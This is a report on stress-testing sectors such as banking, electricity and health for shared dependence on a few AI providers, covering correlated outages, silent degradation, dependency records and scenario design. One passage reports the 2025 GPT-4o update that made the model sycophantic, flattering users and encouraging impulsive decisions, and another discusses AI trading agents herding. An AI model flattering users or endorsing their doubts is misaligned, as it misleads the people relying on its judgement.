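# System-wide stress tests and scenario exercises for sectors that depend on AI

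## What system-wide stress tests are and why AI dependence calls for them

A stress test estimates how a firm or system would fare under a specified severe event. Most stress tests cover one organisation at a time, but a system-wide stress test covers a whole sector, such as banking or electricity supply, including the effects its members have on one another. Financial regulators developed a version for market crises, and power engineers developed one for broken lines and failed generators. Critical services such as banks, grid operators and hospitals now increasingly rely on AI models from a few companies. This gives them a newer shared weakness, because a fault at one of those companies can reach many of them within the hour.

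In a hypothetical case, a widely used language model starts to return errors on a weekday morning. A bank uses it to screen payments for fraud, a hospital group uses it to sort referrals by urgency, and an electricity supplier uses it to handle reports of power cuts. All three have continuity plans that involve switching to another product, but each backup depends on the model's provider. The bank's backup comes from a different software company, which built it on the same provider's model. The hospital group's is an older version of the model, running on the provider's machines. The electricity supplier's comes from a chatbot firm, and the supplier learns only during the outage that the firm relies on the same provider. Each organisation had tested its plan, and the tests had succeeded because the provider was running at the time.

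Something close to this happened on 3 September 2026. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors on its Claude models from 6.23 am Pacific time, Grok (the model of SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) failed at about 6.30, and OpenAI said its problems began at about 7.43. All three had recovered by 10.05. Staff at Duke University confirmed the OpenAI failure at 11.11 am Eastern time and added 18 minutes later that Claude was also having problems, according to Duke IT's incident log, *AI* (2026).

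Nobody has established a common cause for the three failures. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers' status pages do not establish a shared cloud or network failure. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to unnamed "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site, so a shared data centre may explain two of the failures. Some users suspected that people leaving Grok and Claude had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error. Whatever the cause, an organisation can lose several nominal alternatives at once, as Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* notes.

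### What a test of one firm leaves out

The usual advice after such a morning is to test the backup. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* suggests taking the main model out of a workflow for a while and checking that employees can finish the same task through the fallback, meaning the way a service continues without its AI component. This is worth doing because it exposes missing permissions, incompatible software and untrained staff. But it cannot reveal that a backup would fail at the same time as the main model, because the testers switch off only that model and leave everything else running.

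KPMG (2026) reported that more than nine in ten banking executives believe they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, while around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. These figures call for some caution because KPMG sells advice on the subject. More diligent testing by each bank would still leave a gap. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when a sector builds many services on the same few models, it acquires a dependency that individual firms cannot see on their own or remove with their own controls.

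A common dependency is a model, provider, dataset or data centre on which many organisations rely at once. It causes correlated failures, in which several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if two AI services are each down for 1% of the year and their failures are independent, both are down together for 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime instead comes from a shared data centre, both are down together for about 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours. A customer who checks either service's record sees 99% availability with or without the shared data centre.

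*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on generative AI in US banks, contains an equation for the same idea. For two banks *i* and *j*,

$$Corr_{ij}^{AI} = Corr_{ij}^{baseline} + \delta \cdot D_i \cdot D_j \cdot VendorOverlap_{ij}$$

The baseline is the correlation that the banks have anyway because both face the same interest rates and economy. *D* is 1 for a bank that has adopted generative AI and 0 for one that has not. Vendor overlap runs from 0 to 1, and δ is the extra correlation when the overlap is complete. Because the terms multiply, a bank that adopted its model two years ago becomes more exposed as soon as a competitor signs with the same vendor, even if nothing has changed inside the bank and the two have never lent to each other.

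AI systems from different vendors can also fail together. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one model that everyone has adopted from the joint failure of different models whose developers used similar data or designs. A list of suppliers would reveal the first risk but could easily miss the second.

A shock can also have second-round effects, which are harms caused by how others react to it. When an AI provider fails, users and automatic switching software move their traffic to a competitor. Info-Tech Research Group warns that this redirected traffic and repeated retries can overload the competitor just as the industry starts relying on it as a backup.

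So far, finance offers better evidence on this point than AI does. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran its first system-wide exploratory scenario, asking banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same hypothetical shock, a sudden rise in the yields on UK government and corporate bonds. Firms other than banks had overestimated their access to cash, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England’s First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default*. Insurance Journal (2024) reported the Bank's conclusion that not all of them would get the funding they needed. A hedge fund planning alone can reasonably count on a loan from its bank, but if every fund counts on the same few banks on the same day, their plans cannot all work, and nobody can discover this by reading only one of them.

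### Three kinds of shock

The simplest shock is a service outage. OpenAI has described a ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes in which a configuration change sent far more web traffic than intended to a small part of the available capacity. Users could not load the page or sign in. People know when an outage like this has begun, can time it, and have a reason to switch to their backup.

None of that holds when a service keeps running but gives wrong results. Shelby calls the main form of this silent degradation, in which the AI service remains available while its outputs get worse. In Shelby's example, a firm uses a credit-scoring model on a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time and the availability monitors show no fault, but the scores drift further from the real risk of default. An outside provider can cause the same result by changing the underlying model, and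 the drift may then start for all its customers in the same week. The backup goes unused because nobody sees a reason to switch to it. A second AI system that checks the first is a weaker safeguard than it looks if both use the same model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a sector that standardises on one model for its monitoring as having a shared blind spot.

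AI systems can also cause harm by acting in similar ways, even when each works as its designers intended. This mainly concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions by themselves, such as reading the news, deciding to sell a bond and placing the order. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* stresses that agents use connected tools under delegated authority, so the danger depends on their access and the controls around them as well as on the model's ability. If the agents of a hundred funds all read the same bad news and sell, they may together start a crash, even though each sale is defensible on its own.

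In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how markets could behave when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. The concern also applies outside trading, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of content-monitoring systems that converge on the same mistaken view of what people may say online.

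Outages have already happened, but harm from agents acting alike is still mostly a forecast, at least in finance. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor, wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when trading agents would herd.

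### Two methods to borrow from

Macroprudential stress tests, which come from finance, are aimed at the whole financial system. More familiar bank tests assess each institution separately. The Federal Reserve's *2026 final supervisory stress test scenarios* (2026), for instance, are used to estimate large banks' losses, revenues, expenses and resulting capital in a hypothetical recession. A macroprudential test adds the firms' effects on one another, as the Bank of England's exercise did. Both kinds of test assume that the trouble starts in the economy or the markets, where past crises offer some guide to how severe it can be. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) objects that current tests use macroeconomic scenarios and do not assess correlated failures of AI models. No past crisis shows how severe those failures could be. The method also relies on people to make the important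 decisions and to predict them when a regulator asks. If an AI agent will make the decision, the risk manager who fills in the questionnaire has to guess what the software will do.

Power engineers use contingency analysis to test how a grid would respond to the unexpected loss of a line, generator or other element. They remove one element from a computer model of the network, calculate how the power flows redistribute, and look for lines that would overload or voltages that would leave their safe range. Then they put the element back and remove the next. The usual standard, N-1, requires a grid to keep working after losing any single element. This method assumes a complete list of elements, each either in service or out of it, and treats most simultaneous losses as too unlikely to plan for. Engineers make exceptions for known physical links, such as two circuits that hang from the same tower.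 A forecasting model that many control rooms share is much like such a link, but it appears on no list of lines and generators. It can be wrong in all those control rooms at once while every element is still in service, and the engineers then begin their analysis with incorrect estimates of supply and demand.

### The order of work

A test of AI dependence that borrows from both methods has six steps.

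1. Map which services use AI, and trace each product back to the model, provider and data centre behind it.
2. Choose scenarios. The usual standard is "severe but plausible": worse than normal experience, yet able to happen.
3. Calibrate them, which means fixing how many systems fail, how badly and for how long.
4. Calculate the effects, second-round effects included.
5. Rehearse the response.
6. Act on the results, for example by changing a supplier or paying to keep a manual process alive.

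Errors in early steps carry through to later ones. In the invented case at the start, a careful calculation based on a bad map would have counted three working backups when there were none. Later results also feed back into earlier steps. The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* explains that the Bank ran a second round because the firms' first answers had revealed behaviour it wanted to include.

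A scenario exercise is a rehearsal in which people or systems respond to an invented event as it unfolds. A stress test can quantify the payments that would fail if a cloud provider were disrupted, but an exercise is needed to discover that two regulators each expected the other to call the provider. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of UK financial firms and authorities, simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and that the authorities scheduled another exercise for December on how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once.

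### AI that fails and AI that loses value

News reports also use "AI stress test" to mean a test of what would happen if AI companies fell in value. Regulators want to know this because investors have put very large sums into those companies. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported the Bank of England's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bond issuance by investment-grade companies. Such a test estimates losses on shares and loans, in a scenario where every AI tool may keep working. A hospital that owns no shares can still lose its referral system to an outage while markets are calm.

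One institution may run both kinds of test under the same name. The Bank's current system-wide scenario, on private markets, includes a fall in AI valuations. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was an option for the next scenario, but that the Bank had not decided. It listed a valuation bubble, cyber weaknesses and herding agents as the worries behind that option. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee also called for AI-specific stress tests, but referred to "AI-driven market shocks", which could mean either kind. Breeden was more careful in replying to the committee, and discussed the use of AI in financial services and the risks of investing in AI under separate headings. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, likewise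 lists AI-related optimism among the threats to markets and covers cyber risk and the resilience of technology suppliers separately.

The two dangers could occur together, because a provider that can no longer raise money might cut back or withdraw a service its customers depend on. Such a scenario falls within this report's scope once the service degrades.

Attackers who use AI pose a different problem. The Bank's 2027 operational stress test will include a scenario on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Business Quarter reports that the scenario centres on sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption that follows. Such an attack could stop an AI service or corrupt its results, and so set off the shocks described above. But a bank that uses no AI could also do badly in the test.

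## Finding out where AI is used in critical services

Before testers can work out what would happen if an AI model failed, they need to know who uses it and for what. Few organisations can tell from their existing records. According to Shelby, one reason is that in regulated firms, the staff who govern AI and the staff who keep services running rarely share a register. The AI staff check a model for accuracy and fairness, while the resilience staff plan for the loss of buildings, computers and suppliers. As a result, a model can pass every check and still be missing from the firm's plans for disruption.

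### One record for each use

Testers need a record for each use of AI, rather than for each model or firm. A bank may run one model both to draft marketing emails and to screen payments, and losing it would matter within minutes for the payments and hardly at all for the emails. The invented hospital group from the previous section, which sorts referrals by urgency, might fill in its record like this:

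| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service supported | Sorting 900 referrals a day by urgency, for four hospitals |
| Model and version | Model A, version 3.2, inside a software vendor's product |
| Provider | Company A, reached through the vendor |
| Cloud host | Cloud X, Dublin |
| Degree of autonomy | Puts each referral in a queue; nurses check only those marked urgent |
| Time until harm if it stops | Six hours, after which urgent patients miss same-day review |
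| Substitute | Version 2.9 of Model A, also on Cloud X; nurses sorting by hand, 250 a day |

If Company A or Cloud X failed, both versions of the model would be unavailable and only the nurses could handle referrals, so the backlog would grow by 650 a day. An entry that read "manual process available" would be true but would not show that backlog.

The six hours can be compared with the hospitals' impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to a service that they have decided in advance to accept. UK financial firms must already set an impact tolerance for each important service and map the resources that the service depends on. But the six-hour figure applies only if the model stops working. If the model instead marked urgent cases as routine, the nurses would never see them, because they check only the cases marked urgent. The record therefore also needs an estimate of how long wrong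 results would take to cause harm. The autonomy entry helps with this estimate because it shows who, if anyone, would notice the errors.

Records from different firms are easier to combine if the firms all use the same scale for autonomy. The UK's financial regulators used a four-level scale for AI agents in their 2026 survey, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% had agents that support people's decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The hospitals' tool would be on the second level. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments.

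### What surveys can fill in

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, survey the UK financial sector every two years. The 2024 figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and from later comparisons with it. The 2026 figures come from DIGIT and from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

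| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Outside suppliers' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Outside suppliers' share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| High-materiality systems as a share of all | 16% | 7% |
| Three largest cloud providers' share | 73% | 79% |

"High-materiality" is the firms' own rating of how much a system matters to their business. The regulators warn that the two groups of respondents differ, so small changes may mean little. The rise from 35% to 53% is harder to dismiss, and it concerns the systems that matter most to a tester. High-materiality systems make up a smaller share of the total than in 2024 because firms have added minor systems faster, but Wraight notes that the number of high-materiality systems rose.

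In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud services, of models and of data. The three most commonly named model suppliers accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, up from 18% in 2022. Each mention counts equally, whether the supplier's model screens every payment at a bank or summarises meetings. A firm that buys a fraud-detection product may also name the product's vendor because it does not know whose model the product uses. If several vendors use the same model, the true concentration is higher than 44%.

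Surveys cannot fully show where AI is used, because firms often do not know. In the 2026 survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy and 77% reported it for those they build, while 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of the total, so the results would change noticeably if a few of them declined to answer. Because the published results are anonymous totals, an outside tester also cannot see which banks share a provider.

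Comparisons between countries are harder still. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), an analysis published by the European Central Bank (ECB) on 18 November 2026, draws on many surveys. These are not directly comparable because their definitions, populations and questions differ, according to *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026). In one of them, by the EU's statistics office, about 20% of EU businesses used some AI in 2025, but a business counts as a user whether it uses AI to run payments or to format slides. The ECB analysis found that banks and asset managers can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because a small group of companies supplies the models and cloud services. It called for better data on AI use.

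Building a model in-house removes only part of this shared risk. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* suggests that banks can depend less on outsiders by developing their own AI. But in 13 workshops with banks about their credit and fraud models, ECB Banking Supervision found that most had built the models themselves and that cloud companies tended to host them. Such a bank's record would list the bank itself as the provider, but it might list the same host as its competitors' records.

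In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a set of direct and proxy indicators that authorities can use to track AI adoption. They cover six areas, including adoption levels and dependence on outside suppliers, according to A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors*. The public sources that the FSB reviewed include patent filings, job adverts and company disclosures. For example, if a bank posts several adverts for engineers who know one provider's tools, that is weak evidence that it is building on them. A case study in the same report examines AI suppliers by how critical their services are, how concentrated the market is and how easily customers could replace them. These closely match the hospital record's entries for time until harm, provider and substitute.

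The indicators can show that a sector is becoming more dependent on AI, but they do not link a particular service to a particular model. Authorities also have little data for them so far. When the FSB asked how authorities monitor AI, it received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected some data on adoption, usually through occasional surveys, but only a few asked how critical each application was, and few collected data on whether AI makes firms' market behaviour more alike. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption* notes that authorities also lack an agreed definition of AI.

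### Contracts, purchases and usage data

Contracts are firmer evidence than survey answers, and EU supervisors already collect their details. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services. Shelby notes that an AI system supporting a financial service falls under the Act like any other technology. For each contract, the firm records the supplier, the type of service and the business function that depends on it. For critical functions, it also records how hard the supplier would be to replace and which subcontractors help provide the service. National authorities collect the registers and pass them to the EU's supervisory authorities, which can compare thousands of them and count how many firms name the same company, something outsiders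 cannot do with an anonymous survey.

But the register's designers had ordinary IT in mind. For each contract, a firm must choose one of 19 service types, such as cloud software or data analysis, and none of them is AI. The register also has no field for a model or its version. If a bank downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone run a copy, it may not sign a contract for the model.

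The results reflect this design. In November 2025 the EU authorities used the registers to name 19 technology suppliers as critical. The list includes cloud, telecoms, software and data companies, but no company that mainly develops AI models. Wraight reports that the first four suppliers the UK Treasury has placed under financial regulators' oversight as "critical third parties" are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies host a great deal of AI and some also sell models, so the lists are useful, but they would not help a tester find out which banks would be affected if a model developer withdrew a version.

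Procurement records are more useful outside finance because public bodies publish many of their contracts. A contract notice normally gives the buyer, the supplier, the price and the dates. But it may name a reseller and describe the purchase as "patient administration software", without mentioning an AI model. It also shows what a body bought, which can differ from what it uses. A hospital may pay for an AI add-on that nobody switches on, or receive a new one free in an update two years after the notice.

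Providers have the best evidence of actual use, since every request to a model passes through their systems or those of a cloud partner. Anthropic publishes some of its data as an index, which the ECB analysis cites. Automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions on the Claude.ai website in August 2025, up from 27% in January, which suggests that people were handing over whole tasks more often. The index covers only one company's product, and a rise in automation across all users can't be used to work out how any particular hospital or bank uses AI.

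Even a provider's private logs may not show which organisations are at risk. In the earlier case of the electricity supplier and the chatbot firm, the provider would see the chatbot firm's traffic but might never learn that the electricity supplier uses the chatbot. Only the chatbot firm knows both who provides its AI and who its customers are.

### Dependence that nobody wrote down

Some dependence on AI stays hidden because vendors add it to software that customers already use. A routine update can add an AI feature to an accounting or patient-records system under a contract that predates the feature. In the 2024 survey, UK firms put embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most over three years. At each renewal, a customer can ask every software vendor which models the product calls and whether the product still works with those models switched off. The questions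 should also cover the vendor's own suppliers.

Staff can also create a dependence without telling anyone, by using a private chatbot account to write reports or check code. An industry speaker quoted in Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) thought AI use may already be more extensive than surveys suggest, and unapproved use could be one reason. Network logs and expense claims will reveal some of it. An amnesty probably works better than a search, because employees who expect punishment will use chatbots on their phones instead. The tester mainly needs to know whether a team could finish its work on time without the tool.

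The hardest case to spot is two vendors that run on one model, since each customer's paperwork can be in perfect order. Suppose ten firms buy fraud screening from five vendors, two firms to each, and every firm has named a different vendor as its backup:

| Vendor | Customers | Model it runs on | Customers' backup vendor | Backup's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Firms 1 and 2 | P | B | P |
| B | Firms 3 and 4 | P | C | P |
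| C | Firms 5 and 6 | P | D | Q |
| D | Firms 7 and 8 | Q | E | Q |
| E | Firms 9 and 10 | Q | A | P |

A register of contracts lists only vendors, so it misses the dependence on shared models that the model column shows. In the register, the failure of any one vendor affects only two of the ten firms, and both can switch to a backup. But if model P fails, firms 1 to 6 lose their fraud screening together. Firms 5 and 6 can switch to vendor D, but firms 1 to 4 have no working backup because theirs also run on P. If models P and Q both run in the same cloud company's data centres, a failure there stops fraud screening at all ten firms. The two models might also make the same mistakes while both are running. No register can reveal this, so it has to be estimated during calibration.

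Organisations can use real outages to check such a map with little effort. An organisation can search its logs from the overlapping failures of 3 September 2026, list every service that slowed down or produced errors, and compare the list with its records. Any affected service not recorded as using AI needs an explanation. Banks have plenty of incidents to examine this way. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). The check will miss a service that runs only at night, or one whose backup worked so smoothly that nobody noticed.

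### Thinner records outside finance

Finance has better records than other critical sectors mainly because its regulators already required lists of suppliers before AI became common. The electricity sector also has detailed lists, but for a different purpose. North American reliability standards require grid companies to identify computer systems whose loss or misuse would harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, a very short limit for the "time until harm" entry. A control-room system clearly meets this test, but a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand may not, because its errors take hours to matter. A forecasting service that many grid operators share could therefore be missing from every list. A tester would have to ask the operators directly, starting with how they forecast demand, wind and sunshine.

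The most useful figures on hospitals come from the United States. In a survey published in 2025 by the federal office for health information technology, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their electronic patient records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These models estimate, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. Most of these hospitals used models from the company that supplied their records system, and a few companies supply most US hospitals. This suggests that many hospitals rely on the same few suppliers for predictive AI, but the survey doesn't cover which model versions they use or how soon patients would come to harm if the models failed. It also predates much of the spread of generative tools that write up consultations.

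Governments publish lists of their own AI uses, with uneven results. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, counted 1,110 uses at 11 selected agencies in 2024, nearly twice the 571 of the year before, though better reporting may explain part of the rise. UK departments are supposed to publish a record for each significant algorithmic tool, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025. Both schemes aim to show citizens how officials make decisions about them. Someone running a stress test could learn from these records what a tool does and often who supplies it, but would still need to find out which cloud provider hosts it and what could replace it if it failed.

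| Sector | Best starting point | Main gap for a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Contract registers and regulators' surveys | Models behind vendors |
| Electricity | Lists of critical control systems | Forecasting and other slower-acting tools |
| Health | Hospital surveys and records-system suppliers | Versions, hosts and time until harm |
| Government | Published lists of AI uses | Completeness, hosts and substitutes |

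### Objections to keeping such records

Cost is the most common worry, and supervisors told the FSB that even surveys are expensive. Tracing one product through its vendor to a model and a data centre can take weeks of correspondence. But firms do not need a full record for every system. If a bank has 200 AI systems and the UK average of 7% applies, 14 are high-materiality, and the bank can easily keep full records for those. Records for the other 186 should name at least the provider and host, because a firm's rating reflects only how important a system is to that firm. An identity-checking tool that is minor to each bank could matter a great deal if every bank in the country used it and all of them had to turn customers away on the same morning.

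Vendors may object that their choice of model is a trade secret. In the 2026 UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on buying AI. A regulator can reduce the problem by collecting the names in confidence and telling a customer only that its main product and its backup share a model. If vendor C in the example refused to name its model, the tester could still run the calculation twice, once with C on model P and once with C on model Q. In both cases the worst single failure leaves four firms with neither product, although which four depends on the model C uses.

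Records also go out of date. A vendor can replace a model overnight, and some products send each request to whichever model is cheapest or least busy. Eurofi's discussion raised the prospect of AI agents that make it easier to switch providers, which would make entries go out of date even sooner. A survey every two years is too infrequent to track these changes. Contracts can require vendors to give notice of a change, and where a product switches between models automatically, the record should list all of them. The service itself, the time until harm and the number of referrals a nurse can sort in a day may stay accurate for a year or more, so an organisation can check the model and host every month and review the rest annually. Each entry needs a date so that testers know how far to trust it.

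The most serious objection to a central map of AI use is that it would show an attacker which supplier to hit, which services would fail and how long they could hold out. Much of this risk already exists, because attackers can learn the names of the main providers from press releases and job adverts, and EU authorities hold supplier registers for finance. The sensitive new information would be how soon an outage causes harm and how much capacity the substitute has. Organisations can keep those details themselves and send the central body only the service, provider, model and host, which are enough to find common dependencies. The central body would then have to request the missing figures for each test and delete them afterwards. This would slow each test, but a stolen copy of the map would no longer show which hospital could hold out for the least time.

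## Choosing scenarios beyond a provider outage

Once testers know which services depend on which models, they have to decide what should go wrong in the test. Any set of scenarios should include an outage in which a provider's service stops completely and later comes back, but this is the easiest failure to handle because everyone can see when it begins and ends. An organisation that has prepared only for outages may cope badly with an AI service that keeps running but gives wrong answers, or with one that a court order permanently removes.

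### Two outages from ordinary software

The two best-documented recent outages show how one supplier's fault spreads, although neither began in an AI model. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large organisations, released a small update that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had hit about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

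*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that scans of US hospitals' internet connections detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitors and systems for viewing medical images. The internet scans could not show how well staff worked around the problem. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but recovery took far longer because someone had to repair each machine by hand. Of the disruptions timed with one of the study's two methods, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

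CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small mismatch. A new kind of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never looked for a value there, and the tests and several releases succeeded. The July update was the first to require the 21st value, and machines crashed when they tried to read it. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

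The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage of about 14 and a half hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of a database service. One copy ran late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database in northern Virginia with no address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the system that manages AWS's servers had fallen so far behind that its tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for getting it working again. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Some customers elsewhere in the world could not use an AWS data service because it checked their logins in Virginia.

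Even a scenario for a clean outage therefore needs two durations, one for the fault and one for the customers' recovery.

The AWS outage also included a small example of a harder problem, in which a system keeps responding but returns bad data. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the centre to bypass the system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass never started and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours.

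### Silent degradation

An AI service can get worse after the provider changes the software on its servers, or as the cases it receives become less like those it was trained on. Everything looks normal to a firm using the service because answers still arrive on time and in the right format, which is all the usual monitors check.

Some of Anthropic's Claude models gave lower-quality responses between early August and early September 2025. InfoQ (2025) summarised the company's account of three overlapping faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Another corrupted some outputs of three models for four to nine days. The third, in software that helps select each next word, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Because each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, users' reports did not point to a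 single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it took too long to notice the problems. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, added another affected model as late as 12 September.

A fault can affect customers of the same model at the same time but unequally, depending on which servers handle their requests. This makes the fault hard to confirm, because a bank that checks with another bank may be told that the other bank has seen no problem.

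Shelby proposes that firms set a tolerance for correctness as well as for downtime, and regularly run "canary" cases whose right answers they already know. How well this works depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a firm runs 50 canaries an hour and a fault affects requests at random. If it affects 16% of requests, the chance that it misses every canary in an hour is 0.84⁵⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. If it affects 1%, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Real faults may not be random. In the 2025 incident, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

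Complaints are another signal, but a noisy one. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported a poll in which more than 60% of over 1,200 respondents said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Annoyed users are more likely to vote, and the poll did not measure the quality of Gemini's answers. A bank that used Gemini would have had to decide whether this evidence justified switching, and a realistic scenario gives participants evidence of about the same quality.

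### An update that changes behaviour

Sometimes a provider's deliberate change to a model has unintended effects. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made a model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers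 felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A customer's own monitoring could easily have missed the change too, because satisfaction scores might have gone up. In a hospital, the harm would come when a doctor entered a tentative diagnosis and the model agreed more readily than it had the week before. An update like this can also reach everyone within a day or two. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and a single default personality for all of them.

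Customers who connect to a model directly can often stay on a fixed version, but a fixed version does not protect against changes to a product built around the model. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, that made it perform worse. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Customers who connected to the models directly were unaffected.

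Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that staff use and internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. One bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it inside the company. Weeks of testing had found nothing wrong with one instruction, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop in one evaluation. The last repair came seven weeks after the first change.

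### Access that someone withdraws

A working model can still become unavailable to a particular customer. A regulator may ban it, a government may impose sanctions, or the provider may end a contract or retire an old version. The provider's status page shows no outage because the model still works for other customers. Any warning goes to the lawyers or the purchasing department, who may not know which services will stop.

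Governments and companies have already cut off access to software that was working. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, announced that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice, amid reports that Anthropic's rival OpenAI would buy Windsurf. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner under new EU sanctions, and restored them about a week later after Nayara went to court. Those services were email and other office software, but a refiner that depended on a foreign company's AI model could lose it in the same way.

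When organisations lose access to a model because they share a country, an owner or a contract clause, a map of technical dependencies will not identify who is affected. A tester has to specify how much notice they get and whether access will ever return. If it won't, a fallback that staff can sustain for only two days is of little use, and the main thing to test is how quickly the organisation can move to another model and check that it works.

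### Rationing at the second provider

When customers of a failed provider switch to its competitor and overload it, the competitor may have to ration its capacity. Some of the switching customers' requests then succeed, while others are delayed or return errors. Each firm's earlier test of its backup succeeded because no other firm was switching that day. The competitor's regular customers are also affected, although they never used the failed provider.

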